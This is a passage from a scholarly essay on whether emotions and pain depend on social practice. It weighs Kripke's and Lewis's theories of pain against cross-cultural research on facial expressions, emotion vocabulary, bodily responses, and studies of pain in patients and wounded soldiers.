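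Some signals coordinate people without reporting anything. When a football referee blows the whistle, the players stop because the whistle stops play, whatever happened in the tackle. Averill could say that a display of anger works partly in this way, by warning the manager and starting negotiations over an apology. The whistle works only on people who accept the referee's authority, but a clenched jaw can warn a stranger who knows nothing of the office, and bared teeth can warn an animal of another species.

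The argument therefore works against any theory on which other people's recognition creates the anger. It is less effective against Barrett's account of the clerk's own anger, on which the clerk's brain has usually finished categorising before anyone else notices. It also doesn't establish what must be present before others recognise the anger. A readiness to hit back would be enough to make the colleague's caution sensible, and Barrett can accept that a creature without the concept of anger may have that readiness.

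### Kripke on pain and heat

A similar point about pain needs no evolutionary argument, because anyone who feels pain is in pain. The philosopher Saul Kripke relied on this thought in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) when discussing a different question, whether pain could be the same thing as the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, in the way that heat is the same thing as the motion of molecules.

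People identify heat by the sensation it gives them, but heat could exist without that sensation. A fire would be hot on a planet with no one to feel it, and creatures with different senses might feel nothing beside it. Pain is different because it can't exist without the feeling by which people identify it. A person whose C-fibres were active but who felt no pain would not be in pain.

Kripke's argument against identifying pain with C-fibre stimulation then goes as follows.

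1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are what he calls rigid designators, names that stand for the same thing in every possible situation.
2. If two such names stand for one thing, they do so necessarily, so neither could exist without the other.
3. But it seems possible for C-fibres to be active without any pain.
4. With heat, we can explain a similar impression away. When people imagine molecular motion without heat, they are really imagining molecular motion that does not *feel* hot.
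5. That explanation is not available for pain, since a pain that did not feel like pain would not be one.

Kripke concludes that these considerations weigh heavily against materialism, though he concedes that the failure of the usual replies does not rule out others. Philosophers still disagree about his argument. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* defends the comparison with heat that Kripke rejects. Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* concludes only that the argument raises a problem for materialism, not that it shows materialism to be false.

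The dispute about recognition depends on step 5, which many materialists also accept, rather than on whether materialism is true. Kripke imagines God creating the world and asks what God would have to do to create heat and pain. God could create heat by setting molecules in motion, and would need to add sentient creatures only for the heat to *feel* hot. But once a creature feels pain, God needs to do nothing more to make that feeling a pain. In particular, God would not need to create neighbours who believe the sufferer. Equally, if a whole village sincerely treated a man as being in agony and he felt nothing, he would not be in pain.

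This is a strong reason to reject the view that recognition confers pain, but it does not rule out every social account. Someone who thinks that pain requires a learned concept could accept all five steps, because step 5 leaves open what a creature needs in order for something to feel like pain.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

The American philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kripke that having a pain and feeling one are the same, but differed from him about what makes a state feel as it does. Lewis argued that a theory of what makes a state pain must be a theory of how that state feels. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) responds to critics who say that materialists forget the feeling, and insists that he denies none of it.

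*Reduction of Mind* (Lewis 1994) starts from folk psychology, what everyone knows about how people's minds work, which associates each mental state with a causal role. Injury typically causes pain, which typically makes people wince, pull away and judge that they are in pain. "Pain" means whatever state occupies that role, and science has to find out which state it is. If it turns out to be a certain pattern of neural activity, then pain in humans is that pattern. Lewis thought the definition alone would also allow pain to occur as electric currents in a silicon chip, or even in an enormous assemblage of beer cans, and that we rule these out in our own case only because of what we know about human bodies.

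Lewis therefore holds that "pain" is not a rigid designator. He compares a time when you were in severe pain with a situation in which a different state occupied the pain role in you and everything else was as similar as possible. Lewis says that you could not tell the two situations apart without laborious investigation. If "pain" were rigid, you would have been in pain in one and not in the other, and you could easily have told them apart. Kripke's supporters will reply that whether you could tell them apart depends on whether the replacement state would have felt the same, which is the point in dispute.

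In 1980 Lewis described two characters whom simpler theories of pain have trouble accounting for. A madman feels pain as we do, but his pain has unusual causes and effects. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. A theory that equates pain with whatever state has pain's usual causes and effects leaves him out. A Martian groans and recoils from injury as we do, but he has no neurons like ours. Small cavities in his feet inflate when he is hurt, so his pain doesn't fit a theory that equates pain with a human brain state.

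Lewis wanted to count both the madman and the Martian as being in pain. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that Lewis first defined pain for a population as the state that plays the pain role in nearly all its members. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. Which population is appropriate depends partly on whether it is the human population, whether the individual belongs to it, whether he is typical of it, and whether it is a natural kind such as a species. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the pain role in other humans.

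Lewis also wanted to say that a mad Martian could be in pain. Alward objects that Lewis's four considerations do not give this result, because each of three populations satisfies two of them.

| Population | Human | He belongs to it | He is typical of it | Natural kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mad Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No |

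Weighting some considerations more heavily would break the tie, but Alward argues that different cases require incompatible weightings. An intelligent robot's appropriate population should presumably be robots of similar design, which are not a natural kind, so being typical has to count for more than being human, whereas for the human madman it has to count for less.

Lewis's theory makes the madman's pain depend partly on other people, but not on a social practice. If a disaster killed every ordinary human and left only people built like the madman, he would be typical of the survivors. His state might then no longer count as pain, although nothing inside him had changed. This strange result is a good reason to doubt the theory. Still, the other members of the population matter only as examples of how creatures of his kind normally work, so his pain depends on them roughly as being an uncle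 depends on having a niece. They don't have to know him, believe him or share any rule with him.

Recognition plays no part in making a state fear or pain on any of these theories, but they differ over whether biology is necessary. On the affect programme theory, a creature that had not evolved an affect programme could at best have something similar. Lewis thinks the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it is made of. Kripke thinks pain without C-fibres seems just as possible as C-fibres without pain. His argument gives no reason to think nerves are necessary, but it also gives no way to find out which other things feel pain.

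### Fear, *metagu* and core-fear

Lutz could accept everything Ekman says about mechanisms and still deny that people on Ifaluk feel fear. Mallon and Stich explain how, using a theory of meaning taken largely from Lewis. If folk psychology gives mental words their meaning, one has to decide how much of a community's common knowledge goes into a word's meaning, and how much of that knowledge must be true of a state before the word applies. A *thick description* theory includes a great deal and requires most of it to be true.

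The Ifaluk word *metagu* names what Lutz described as a kind of fear or anxiety. Islanders typically feel it when they learn that somebody is *song*, or justifiably angry, with them, though an unfamiliar situation can also bring it on. They do not use the word for the fright of a coconut falling nearby or the fear that an erratic drunk inspires. People who are *metagu* become calmer and behave better, and by saying that they feel it they declare themselves harmless. They often apologise, pay a fine or send a gift to the person they offended.

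On a thick description theory, all of this belongs to the meaning of *metagu*, so the word applies only to a state that fits most of it. A driver in Leeds who dreads a court summons may go on to pay a fine, but nobody in Leeds is *song* with him, and no chief will drop the matter if he sends a gift. So neither he nor anyone else in Leeds is *metagu*. Likewise, English speakers associate "fear" with horror films, job interviews, falling objects and running away, and no single state on Ifaluk has most of those connections. The theory therefore implies that there is no fear on Ifaluk, without any evidence about islanders' brains.

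"Fear" might instead name the mechanism that made the trekking guide jump. This is possible on some theories of reference, under which a word can refer to something even when speakers have many false beliefs about it. In that case, *metagu* is a kind of fear if the same mechanism produces it. The local triggers, fines and gifts belong to the layers of culture on either side of the core.

Mallon and Stich take no position on which theory of reference is correct, and they think it hardly matters. If the thick description theory is right, evolutionary psychologists can concede that fear is local and introduce a new term, "core-fear", for all the emotions that depend on the mechanism. They can then say that core-fear is universal, which is all they wanted to claim. A year earlier, Faucher had similarly concluded that a weak constructionism and the evolutionary approach complement each other,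 but he thought that some of the emotions constructionists study would not fit into the combined picture.

On this diagnosis, we need a theory of what emotion words mean before we can infer from Lutz's fieldwork that emotions are not states of the individual organism, or from a shared mechanism that everyone on Earth gets angry. The islanders hold that when two people quarrel, only one can really be *song*, whatever the other believes he is feeling, and they argue every day about who it is. Given the diagnosis, believers in affect programmes can say that both people have the same inner state and that the community gives one of them a status. The constitutive claim is then true of the status, and of *song* if the word covers both the state and the status.

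But the diagnosis assumes that both sides could accept something like Levenson's model. This was reasonable in 2000, since constructionists such as Lutz seldom discussed mechanisms. Barrett, however, could not accept such a model, because she denies that fear has its own inherited circuit, and if she is right, "core-fear" does not refer to anything.

The islanders use one word for the fright of a falling coconut, which makes people jump, and another, *metagu*, for the worry of having offended a chief, which makes them behave. No theory of reference will settle whether one mechanism lies behind both, because that is a question about brains and bodies.

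Researchers also disagree about how consistently the parts of an affect programme occur together. Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* argues that there is surprisingly little evidence that emotions produce the facial expressions Ekman associated with them. It quotes one set of results in which the expected expression appeared in at most 27% of cases for happiness, 11% for fear and none for anger. An inherited programme could exist even if it showed on the face only occasionally, but Ekman's claim that the responses occur together would then be too strong.

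### Whether the diagnosis extends to pain

If Kripke is right, nobody could show that pain is specific to a community in the way that fear is on a thick description theory. One community may associate pain with punishment and another with courage, but these associations don't affect what "pain" refers to, because the feeling fixes the word's reference.

Lewis's theory of meaning, which Mallon and Stich adapt, is open to a constructionist challenge because it applies to "pain" as well as to "fear". Someone could write a thick description of pain that included Psarros's rules about who may complain and who has to help. Pain would then differ between societies whose rules differed. Lewis avoids this result by defining the role in terms of causes and effects and letting a state qualify if it fits the role well enough, but a constructionist could ask why the role should not include entitlements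 too.

Suppose a doctor completely numbs a cook's burned hand. The burn is still there, the manager still excuses the cook from the shift, and colleagues are still sympathetic, but everyone would say that the pain has gone. This suggests that being in pain depends on feeling it, rather than on the injury or how others respond. People treat anger differently. A woman can be angry with her brother for a year and feel no anger for most of that time. Lewis allows in a footnote that people might also call a lasting disposition "pain", as when someone has had back pain since the spring, but even then they mean a disposition to feel pain.

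The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people ordinarily locate pains in parts of the body, as if a pain were a bad condition of the hand, but that common sense also resists this idea. One reason to resist it is that numbing the hand stops the pain without changing the hand's condition.

The meaning of "pain" is tied much more closely to feeling than the meaning of "anger" is, so a theorist who argues that pain is socially constituted cannot rely on a broad definition of the word.

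### Prinz's middle position

Jesse Prinz worked out a position between the two camps long before he and Eickers wrote about social roles. In *Gut Reactions* (2004), he argued that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body, and that it also represents something outside the body because a certain kind of situation regularly causes those changes. The guide feels her heart race and her muscles tighten, and this feeling represents danger, much as the sound of a smoke alarm represents fire. Prinz drew on Lazarus's list of themes to specify these situations.

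Evolution set up some of the connections between situations and bodily changes, and learning can change them. If a society has strict rules about fidelity, its members may come to react to signs of infidelity with bodily changes that evolved for other purposes. The feeling is then jealousy, because it represents infidelity. In Prinz's view, an emotion can therefore be both evolved and constructed.

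Prinz gives culture a larger role than Levenson does. In Levenson's model, cultural learning surrounds an inherited core, whereas the somatic habits that Eickers and Prinz describe are changes in the bodily responses themselves. Prinz also accepts a limited version of the constitutive claim. Two people might feel exactly the same churning and tension, yet one would be jealous and the other angry because their different histories had given the feeling different meanings. Where that history consists of learning a society's rules, the social past is part of what makes the state jealousy. But a person can be jealous without anyone else noticing, and can be afraid of a snake without ever having learned such rules.

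## How far emotions differ between cultures

Prinz and Ekman both expect emotions to vary between cultures, so the important question is what varies. Two peoples may have different *concepts* and so group feelings differently. They may *display* emotions differently, or read the same face in different ways. Their *underlying states* may also differ, so that anger involves different events in the brain and body. Even a difference in underlying states would not by itself show that social practice and recognition constitute emotion.

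### Matching a face to a story

Ekman's best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where he and his colleagues tested people with little contact with the West. Each participant heard a short story through a translator, then picked the face that fitted it from two or three photographs. *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) quotes one of the stories: "He is looking at something which smells bad". Most people chose the face that Ekman expected.

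*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes how he also asked people to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans who saw the posed expressions could usually tell which emotion each person was showing.

Hundreds of later studies used similar methods. In a large meta-analysis that Barrett (2022) discusses in *Context Reconsidered*, 95% of the studies asked people to choose from a short list. People in Western countries gave the expected answer about 85% of the time, compared with about 72% for people in countries less similar to the United States, such as Japan, Malaysia and Ethiopia.

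Barrett objects that the list of options produces some of the agreement. Someone who sees a scowl and has to choose between anger, fear, happiness and three other emotions cannot answer "confusion" or "gastric discomfort". Participants can also use earlier trials to rule out answers. This explains why agreement falls when the list is removed, but a list cannot produce agreement by itself. If the faces meant nothing to people in Malaysia, their answers would have been spread across the options. The understanding shared across cultures may be fairly coarse, however, since telling a smile from a pout requires only a sense of whether the person feels good or bad.

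These experiments tested how people read displays, and the posing task tested how they produce them on request, but neither measured what anyone was feeling.

### Sorting faces without a list

Gendron, Barrett and colleagues did not ask participants to choose from a list. They worked with the Himba, who herd goats and cattle, in two remote villages in north-western Namibia, and with Americans at a science museum in Boston. Each participant received 36 photographs of six people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of the participants sorted the photographs freely into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same. The other half heard words for the six states before and during the sorting. The Himba dialect has words for all six. The analysis covered 54 Himba and 67 Americans.

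When participants sorted faces freely into piles, Americans made separate piles for smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed sad faces with disgusted ones. The Himba grouped the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, but did not separate the scowling, sad and disgusted faces. To describe their piles, Himba participants used an average of 2.4 action terms, such as "laughing" or "looking at something", and 0.8 emotion words. Americans used an average of 0.8 action terms and 4.5 emotion words.

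Gendron and colleagues also calculated how often faces were sorted into piles where most of the faces posed the same emotion as they did. The average was 50% for the Himba and 67% for the Americans. They concluded that people need emotion concepts to see emotions in faces, but their evidence for a cultural difference is better than their evidence for this explanation. Hearing emotion words raised the score for the two groups combined only from 54% to 59%, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The words helped the Americans separate sadness from disgust, but the Himba still formed clear groups only for smiling and wide-eyed faces.

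The Himba may have formed even those two groups by how pleasant or agitated the faces looked rather than by emotion, since smiles were the only pleasant expressions in the set and the wide-eyed faces were the most agitated. An earlier team had reached the opposite conclusion about voices, reporting that Himba and British listeners recognised emotions in each other's cries and laughs.

The experiment is evidence about how people interpret displays, and perhaps about which concepts come to mind first. It does not show that the Himba feel anger differently, since someone who describes a face as "looking at something" may still know what it is to be furious with a neighbour.

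### A threatening face in the Trobriand Islands

People in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea gave one of Ekman's faces a different meaning. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed six faces to 72 adolescents there. Half were asked to point to the person who felt a given emotion, and half to the person with a given social motive, such as wanting to threaten somebody.

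Everyone picked the smile for happiness, and 53% picked the pout for sadness. For anger, only 6% picked the scowl, while 56% picked the gasping face, with wide eyes and an open mouth, which Western psychologists use to represent fear. For threat, 69% picked the gasping face. In a second study, Crivelli and colleagues asked 58 other Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47%.

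The second study used a story, so it did not depend on finding a Trobriand word that means exactly "anger". However, the photographs showed Westerners, and the participants were teenagers. Crivelli and colleagues also note that Westerners, too, see the gasping face as a threat when they know that something has angered the person.

They interpret their results through behavioural ecology, the view that faces are tools for influencing other people and need not reveal any particular inner state. Maori dancers, for example, make a similar face in the haka to frighten an audience. This theory differs from Barrett's, and it weakens any inference from faces to feelings. If a man can threaten a rival with a gasping face whatever he feels, then the face's different meanings in Madrid and the Trobriands are little evidence about whether anger differs between the two places.

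*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two more studies, from northern Tanzania, that also found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces. Barrett counts eleven articles since 2008 that gave people in small-scale societies more freedom in how they answered, and all of them found considerable variation.

### Faces by the thousand

Researchers who favour universality have moved from a few posed photographs to very large collections of natural expressions. In 2021 Alan Cowen and his colleagues used neural networks to identify sixteen kinds of facial expression, and the settings in which each appeared, in six million online videos from 144 countries. Expressions labelled "awe", for instance, often appeared with fireworks. About 70% of such associations were the same across twelve world regions.

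The videos show expressions in the settings where people actually make them, which Ekman's photographs could not do. But the network learned its sixteen categories from labels supplied by English-speaking raters. The results therefore show that certain facial expressions occur in similar settings in many countries, but not that people there would call them awe or triumph. People who post videos online also already share a good deal of culture.

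Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, dealt with the problem of labels by having 5,833 participants in six countries rate expressions in their own languages. The participants copied the faces in 4,659 photographs and rated each for 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network extracted 28 dimensions of meaning from the resulting 423,193 expressions. Brooks and colleagues found strong evidence that 21 were universal, and varying degrees of cultural difference in the rest.

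The result from the six countries does not necessarily contradict the findings from Namibia, because the samples and tasks were very different. Participants in the six countries rated faces using the researchers' list of emotions, and Barrett objects to the use of such lists. A Himba herder with no list and an online participant with 48 options could both answer sincerely and still differ, because the online participant was asked about emotions and the herder was free to describe what the face was doing.

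*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies twelve dimensions of facial expression that track differences in reported experience. This comes closer to evidence about the underlying states, although how people report an emotion still depends on the concepts they have.

### Athletes who have never seen a face

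If people learn expressions by copying what they see, people born blind should make different ones. The psychologist David Matsumoto and the photographer Bob Willingham compared the expressions of sighted and blind judo athletes at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. They analysed more than 4,800 photographs, which included athletes from 23 countries (Medical Xpress, 2008).

In one study, researchers photographed blind athletes just after a medal match and at two points in the medal ceremony, then coded which facial muscles had moved. Apart from some movements of the head and eyes, expressions did not differ between athletes who were blind from birth, athletes who had lost their sight later and sighted athletes. The blind athletes also controlled their expressions as the sighted ones did. For example, an athlete who had just lost a final might look sad on the mat but smile politely when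 receiving the silver medal.

Valente, Theurel and Gentaz (2017), in *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies of blind people. Seventeen of these provided evidence that blind people's spontaneous expressions follow the same pattern as sighted people's. Posed expressions differ more. In one experiment, judges recognised fear in 15% of the faces that blind participants posed and 38% of those that sighted participants posed. They recognised surprise in only 11% of the blind participants' poses.

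Barrett's *Emotional "expressions" in congenitally blind individuals* denies that people born blind make the expressions that Ekman's theory predicts. Her first example is a study in which blind and sighted adults listened to descriptions of situations. Their expressions are more comparable to those in the posing experiments than to the reactions of athletes who had just lost a judo final, which helps to explain why she and Matsumoto reach opposite conclusions. Spontaneous expressions are better evidence of whether people need to see an expression to make it.

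The findings on blind athletes do not show that facial expressions of emotion are innate, although the press release on the study suggested they do. Valente and colleagues describe a rival explanation, "culture-constant learning", in which people everywhere learn the same expressions because they meet the same kinds of situations and get the same responses. Scientific American's *Blind athletes provide clues about the nature of our emotions* similarly notes that the athletes' families could have reinforced some expressions by talking about them. For example, a mother can tell a blind daughter that she has a lovely smile, or that she should smile when someone gives her a present.

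Some learning of this kind clearly happens. In one study, blind children aged six to thirteen who received a toy they did not want hid their disappointment behind a smile, as sighted children did. But learning does not explain the earliest expressions well, because blind babies smile at a parent's voice from their fourth week, before they could have had much training. Most plausibly, people inherit some expressions and learn, with or without sight, when to use them.

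### Why agreement on faces leaves the question open

Even if everyone on Earth smiled when happy and scowled when angry, this could still be the result of a culture that all humans share. Babies everywhere depend on carers, and a baby whose smile keeps a carer close has a reason to smile again. People in every society also quarrel, so they have chances to learn what an angry face achieves. A practice that arose from these conditions would be as universal as an inherited reflex.

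An emotion could depend on social practice even if its expression is inherited. People inherit the ability to raise an arm, but raising an arm at an auction is a bid only because of the practice of bidding. Similarly, an inherited scowl could be one component of an emotion that also requires a shared concept or rule. Barrett and Averill can both accept that the judo athletes did not have to learn their expressions. Those expressions are strong evidence against the claim that people learn such displays by watching others. But every athlete, blind or sighted, had grown up among people who talk about pride, shame and defeat, so the expressions are not evidence against the claim that social practice constitutes the emotion.

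### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Studies of vocabulary can cover far more societies than fieldwork can. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues searched a database of 2,474 languages for words that cover two concepts. Persian, for example, uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. If speakers tend to use one word for things they find similar, these words show which emotions the speakers of each language consider similar.

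For each of 20 language families, Jackson and colleagues built a network linking 24 emotion concepts and found which concepts clustered together. They then compared the clusters between pairs of families on an index where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The average was 0.09 for emotion concepts and 0.35 for colour concepts, which they analysed in the same way as a check on the method. Among the comparisons where the clusters were more alike than expected by chance, the averages were 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours.

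Language families differ in which emotions they link. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Asia but close to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic ones. Anger was linked to envy in one language family from the Caucasus, and to hate and pride in Austronesian languages. Some Austronesian languages also have a single word for pity and love, similar to the Ifaluk word *fago*.

Language families that were geographically closer tended to have more similar clusters of emotion concepts. The correlation was modest, at about 0.26, but would be expected if people pass emotion concepts on to their descendants and neighbours. The families also shared a common structure. Whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant was the best predictor of the clusters in 13 of the 19 families that could be tested, and how much it arouses the body was the best predictor in the other six. Dominance,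 certainty and sociability mattered much less.

All this is evidence that concepts vary within limits that affect seems to set. Barrett's theory predicts both the variation and the limits, so the evidence supports it. But the doubt about *fago* also applies, since one word can cover several feelings that speakers tell apart. Jackson and colleagues are careful to mention differences in emotional experience only as an intriguing possibility.

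### Bodily responses to anger and fear

Whether the states themselves vary depends partly on how the body responds. If anger were a single inherited programme, we might expect it to produce a characteristic pattern in the heart, lungs and skin. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that had induced emotions in adults, for instance with films or memories, and measured their bodily responses. Barrett was one of the paper's two senior authors.

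The table shows the average change from a person's resting state for some of the measures. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A dash means that fewer than four samples were available.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Breathing rate | Brief sweating responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
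| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | – | – | 0.48 |

Anger and fear look much alike, and sweating responses hardly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied a great deal between studies. For anger, differences between studies accounted for about half of the total variance.

An emotion might still have a pattern that appears only when all the measures are considered together. Siegel and colleagues therefore trained a computer program to use the full set of measures to identify which emotion a study had induced. It was right in 31.5% of 241 cases, which is better than random guessing among the six options, including a neutral state. But 75 of the cases were anger, so a program that always answered "anger" would have been right 31% of the time.

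Defenders of affect programmes can reply, as Levenson has argued, that many laboratory methods are too weak to set off a full emotion, since looking at a picture of a snake is not like meeting one. They can also reply that the word "anger" may cover several mechanisms, as Scarantino and Griffiths suspect. If so, averaging over them would blur any pattern. These replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them gives up the simple prediction that each familiar emotion has its own bodily signature.

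Siegel and colleagues think the variation has a function. A person may shout, cry or freeze in anger, and each requires the heart to work differently. They concede that a proper test would have to measure what each situation required of the body, which few of the studies had done.

### Patterns in the brain

Researchers have had a similar argument about brain imaging. In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and others pooled imaging studies of emotion and found little evidence that any emotion has its own brain region. Regions active during fear, such as the amygdala, were also active during other emotions and non-emotional states.

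In 2015 Tor Wager and his colleagues, again including Barrett, looked for patterns spread over the whole brain. They trained a statistical model on 148 imaging studies. Its accuracy in identifying which of five emotions a study had induced was 66%, compared with 20% for guessing. So brain activity contains information about emotion categories, even though no single region contains it.

Some scientists regard such patterns as the neural signatures of emotions. But a model can tell categories apart without using any feature that all members of a category share. A supermarket could probably tell from a customer's trolley whether they were planning a child's birthday party or a barbecue. Candles, balloons and cake all make a birthday party more likely, though some parents buy none of them. Birthday parties are also a social practice, so a program's ability to detect a category does not show that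 the category is natural.

A signature should also be consistent across studies. Quigley and Barrett (2014), in *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?*, reviewed attempts to classify emotions from bodily responses and found minimal evidence of such consistency. Wager's model, which used brain activity and had to work across many laboratories, did better.

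### Why missing signatures do not make anger social

Even if biology does not make all cases of anger alike, it does not follow that society does. Three guests at a party might each decide to leave. One looks at his watch, another goes quiet, and a third starts hugging everyone. They share no pattern of heartbeat or muscle movement, and the details in their brains probably differ too. Yet each guest's brain alone produces the decision, and each guest could decide to leave without anybody else knowing.

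Anger could be like this. Both Pober's version of the theory of constructed emotion and Lewis's theory of mind allow it. In *Variation is the norm*, Barrett also warns that the missing signatures do not show that emotions are illusions or that bodily responses are random.

The results on bodies and brains therefore bear on whether the state underlying an emotion is uniform, and they count against the strongest versions of affect programme theory. They provide very little evidence about cultural differences, because Siegel and colleagues compared emotions with one another. A person's anger at a traffic jam may differ from their anger at an unfaithful partner as much as anger in Boston differs from anger in Kyoto.

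### The argument in 2025 and 2026

*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes how expressions of basic emotions stayed on the list of human universals until two field teams tested them in small-scale societies in the 2010s. By 2026 many constructionists regarded the matter as settled. Eickers and Prinz assume, without reviewing the evidence, that expressions, triggers, urges to act and even the pleasantness of emotions vary enough to challenge "strong forms of nativism".

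That conclusion is fair for strong forms of the theory that emotions are biologically prepared, on which culture makes hardly any difference. Weaker forms are more plausible, because an inherited component may well explain part of the findings on blind athletes, the millions of videos and the 21 shared dimensions of facial meaning. Barrett says the dispute is now about how much variation such a theory can accommodate before it fails. Neither side has named a figure, and it would be hard to settle on one while the level of agreement found in studies depends so much on the task.

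Eickers and Prinz distinguish emotions that a society creates from emotions that it modifies. Created emotions may include patriotism and the Japanese *amae*, a pleasant feeling of depending on someone's indulgence. Societies modify anger, which is typically aggressive in one group and sullen in another. They argue that what triggers an emotion, how it feels and what it makes people want to do all help determine which emotion it is. If so, a culture that changes these features changes the emotion itself as well as how people show it.

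This makes the cultural evidence more relevant to the nature of emotions, but only if they are right about what defines an emotion. Someone who thinks anger is defined by an inherited core will say that the sullen and the aggressive groups have the same emotion but different habits. Also, most of the large studies have measured facial expressions and words, whereas the argument depends on feelings and urges.

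Comparing cultures cannot easily show whether emotion depends on social practice at all, because every culture has its own practices. The Himba, for example, have their own words for anger and fear, and Trobriand teenagers know what a threat is.

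## How far social practice changes pain

Pain is easier to compare across people than anger, because an experimenter can apply the same heat or electric shock to people from different backgrounds but has no standard insult for provoking anger. The results still need careful interpretation, because a social setting could affect pain in several ways. With a calm colleague nearby, the cook with the burned hand might complain less but hurt as much as ever, feel less pain, or feel no pain at all.

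### Patients, housewives and electric shocks

In 1952 the anthropologist Mark Zborowski compared how 81 Americans, most of them hospital patients, responded to pain. *Variations in the Pain Reactions of Hospital Patients* (Gannon, 1982) summarises the results. The 24 Italians wanted immediate relief and cheered up once they got it. The 31 Jews also wanted relief, but they worried about what the pain meant for their future and often went on complaining after it had eased. The 26 "Old Americans", or Yankees, tended to be optimistic and preferred to be alone, while the other two groups wanted company. The hospital staff shared the Yankee attitude and thought that the Italian and Jewish patients overreacted.

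Zborowski had no way to measure how much any patient hurt. His findings are about how patients complained, whether they wanted company and what worried them. They suggest that two patients who complain equally loudly may be asking for different things.

Richard Sternbach and Bernard Tursky gave electric shocks to 60 American housewives in 1965, 15 each of Yankee, Irish, Italian and Jewish background. They measured each woman's pain *threshold*, the level at which a shock began to hurt, and her *tolerance*, the strongest shock she would accept. According to Gannon, the groups differed on both measures, but only the difference in tolerance was statistically significant. The Yankees had the highest average tolerance, followed by the Jewish, Irish and Italian women.

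Pain tolerance depends on both how much something hurts and how much hurt a person will put up with. Joanna Bourke's history *Pain Sensitivity* describes a McGill University experiment that changed people's willingness to endure pain. When researchers casually told Jewish women that Jews could stand less pain than non-Jews, the women's tolerance rose sharply. Protestant women reacted the same way when told that Christians tolerated less pain than Jews, but not when the comparison was with non-Protestants in general. Pride in one's group can evidently raise tolerance, perhaps without reducing the pain.

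In *Further Physiological Correlates of Ethnic Differences in Responses to Shock*, Tursky and Sternbach report that the ethnic groups also differed in how their skin responded to repeated shocks, in heart rate, and in face temperature. But the groups differed in heart rate even at rest, so some of these differences may reflect how tense the women were about the experiment.

Later studies also found group differences. *The Psychologist* reports that in 2005 Claudia Campbell and colleagues found that 62 African Americans tolerated heat, cold and restricted blood flow less well, on average, than white participants did. Ethnic groups differ in wealth, health and experience of discrimination as well as in customs about pain, and comparing averages cannot show how much each contributes.

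### Wounded soldiers

Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist who served in Italy during the Second World War, noticed that many badly wounded men did not complain of pain. In *Pain in men wounded in battle* (Beecher, 1946), he describes questioning 215 men who had one of five kinds of severe wound. He took consecutive cases where he could, and included only men who were thinking clearly and were not in shock. A third reported no pain, and another quarter reported only slight pain. Three-quarters did not ask for pain relief, although his questions reminded them that it was available.

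The men could still feel other pain. According to *Pain Sensitivity*, a man whose wound did not hurt would protest as vigorously as anyone else when a medic inserted a needle badly. Beecher thought that strong emotion might partly explain why the wounds did not hurt, along with what they meant to the soldiers. A wound took a soldier from danger and exhaustion to the safety of a hospital, whereas a civilian's accident is the beginning of a disaster. Benedetti (2022), in *Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect*, adds that Beecher later found that his civilian patients in the United States needed substantially more pain relief than the soldiers had.

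Pain also varied with the type of wound. Nearly half of the men with penetrating abdominal wounds called their pain bad, compared with 12% of those with chest wounds and 7% of those with head wounds. All of them were leaving the fighting, so the prospect of safety cannot explain the difference. A more likely cause is the blood and intestinal contents that abdominal wounds spill into the abdominal cavity.

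A study of civilians at an emergency clinic by Ronald Melzack, Patrick Wall and a colleague casts doubt on Beecher's explanation. According to the abstract, which a blog reposted as *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005), 51 of 138 patients (37%) felt no pain at the time of injury. Most of these began to hurt within an hour, but some felt no pain for nine hours or more. The patients were mainly embarrassed at having seemed careless or worried about losing wages. None of them saw any benefit in the injury, so an injury can be painless at first without the patient seeing a benefit in it.

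More recent records from war zones also make Beecher's soldiers look less typical. *Demographic clinical and health system characteristics associated with pain assessment documentation* covers US military patients in combat-zone emergency departments from 2010 to 2013. The 3,339 patients with a recorded pain rating averaged 5.5 out of 10, and those with moderate or severe injuries gave higher scores than those with minor ones. The comparison with Beecher's study is limited because he selected severe wounds and asked different questions.

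### Endorphins

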